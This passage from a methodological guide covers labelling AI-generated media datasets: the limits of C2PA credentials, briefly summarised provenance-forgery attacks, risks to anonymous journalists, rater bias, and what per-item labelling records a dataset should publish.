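A mark can also mislead when it is present. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) stresses that the C2PA standard was not designed to determine authenticity, and that its security claims cover only tampering with the credentials and certain parts of the file. For example, a camera could correctly sign a photograph of a screen showing an AI image.

Young and colleagues describe attacks that make genuine photographs look AI-generated and AI images look genuine. Someone can trivially edit a genuine photograph with an AI tool that adds an accurate record of AI use, and a crude checker may then present the whole picture as AI-generated. Someone can also strip the marks from an AI image and use a stolen certificate to sign it as a camera capture. They conclude that conventional offline cameras can't supply high-confidence records without secure hardware. A dataset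 maker should therefore read the whole record, check who signed it, and decide in advance how much AI editing makes an item "AI".

Credentials can also endanger the people behind the media by revealing their identities. Masnick (2026), in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, retells a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS in which a filmmaker wants to leak footage anonymously but has already given her name and email address to editing software that supports credentials. A dataset maker can keep such records private and publish only the class label they support.

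Raters should not see the marks. Young and colleagues expect that people who often encounter credentials may grow more sceptical of content without them. Raters who saw credentials on half a batch might likewise become more willing to call the other half "AI". The team can hide the marks and use the marked items as controls, provided it adds control items from generators and cameras that leave no mark.

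### What a dataset should publish

A dataset should state for each item whether the label rests on provenance or on someone's judgement. For labels that rest on judgement, later users also need:

- The date of every verdict. A release year can't show whether raters changed between the first batch and the last.
- The full instructions, including example items, any stated share of AI items or cost of errors, and every later change. If the rater is a model, this means the exact version and prompt.
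- The mix of each batch: where the items came from, how many control items of each class the team added, whether raters received feedback, and which items the team dropped.
- The control results as counts of hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections, by date and by rater. From a published c alone, nobody can apply the Rogan–Gladen formula.
- Each rater's verdict on each item, under a pseudonym, with any confidence grade or "unsure" answer. A majority label conceals how close the vote was and whether one rater drifted away from the rest.

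The team should keep the control items private for as long as it uses them. Otherwise, future raters could look up the answers, and developers could train models on the items.
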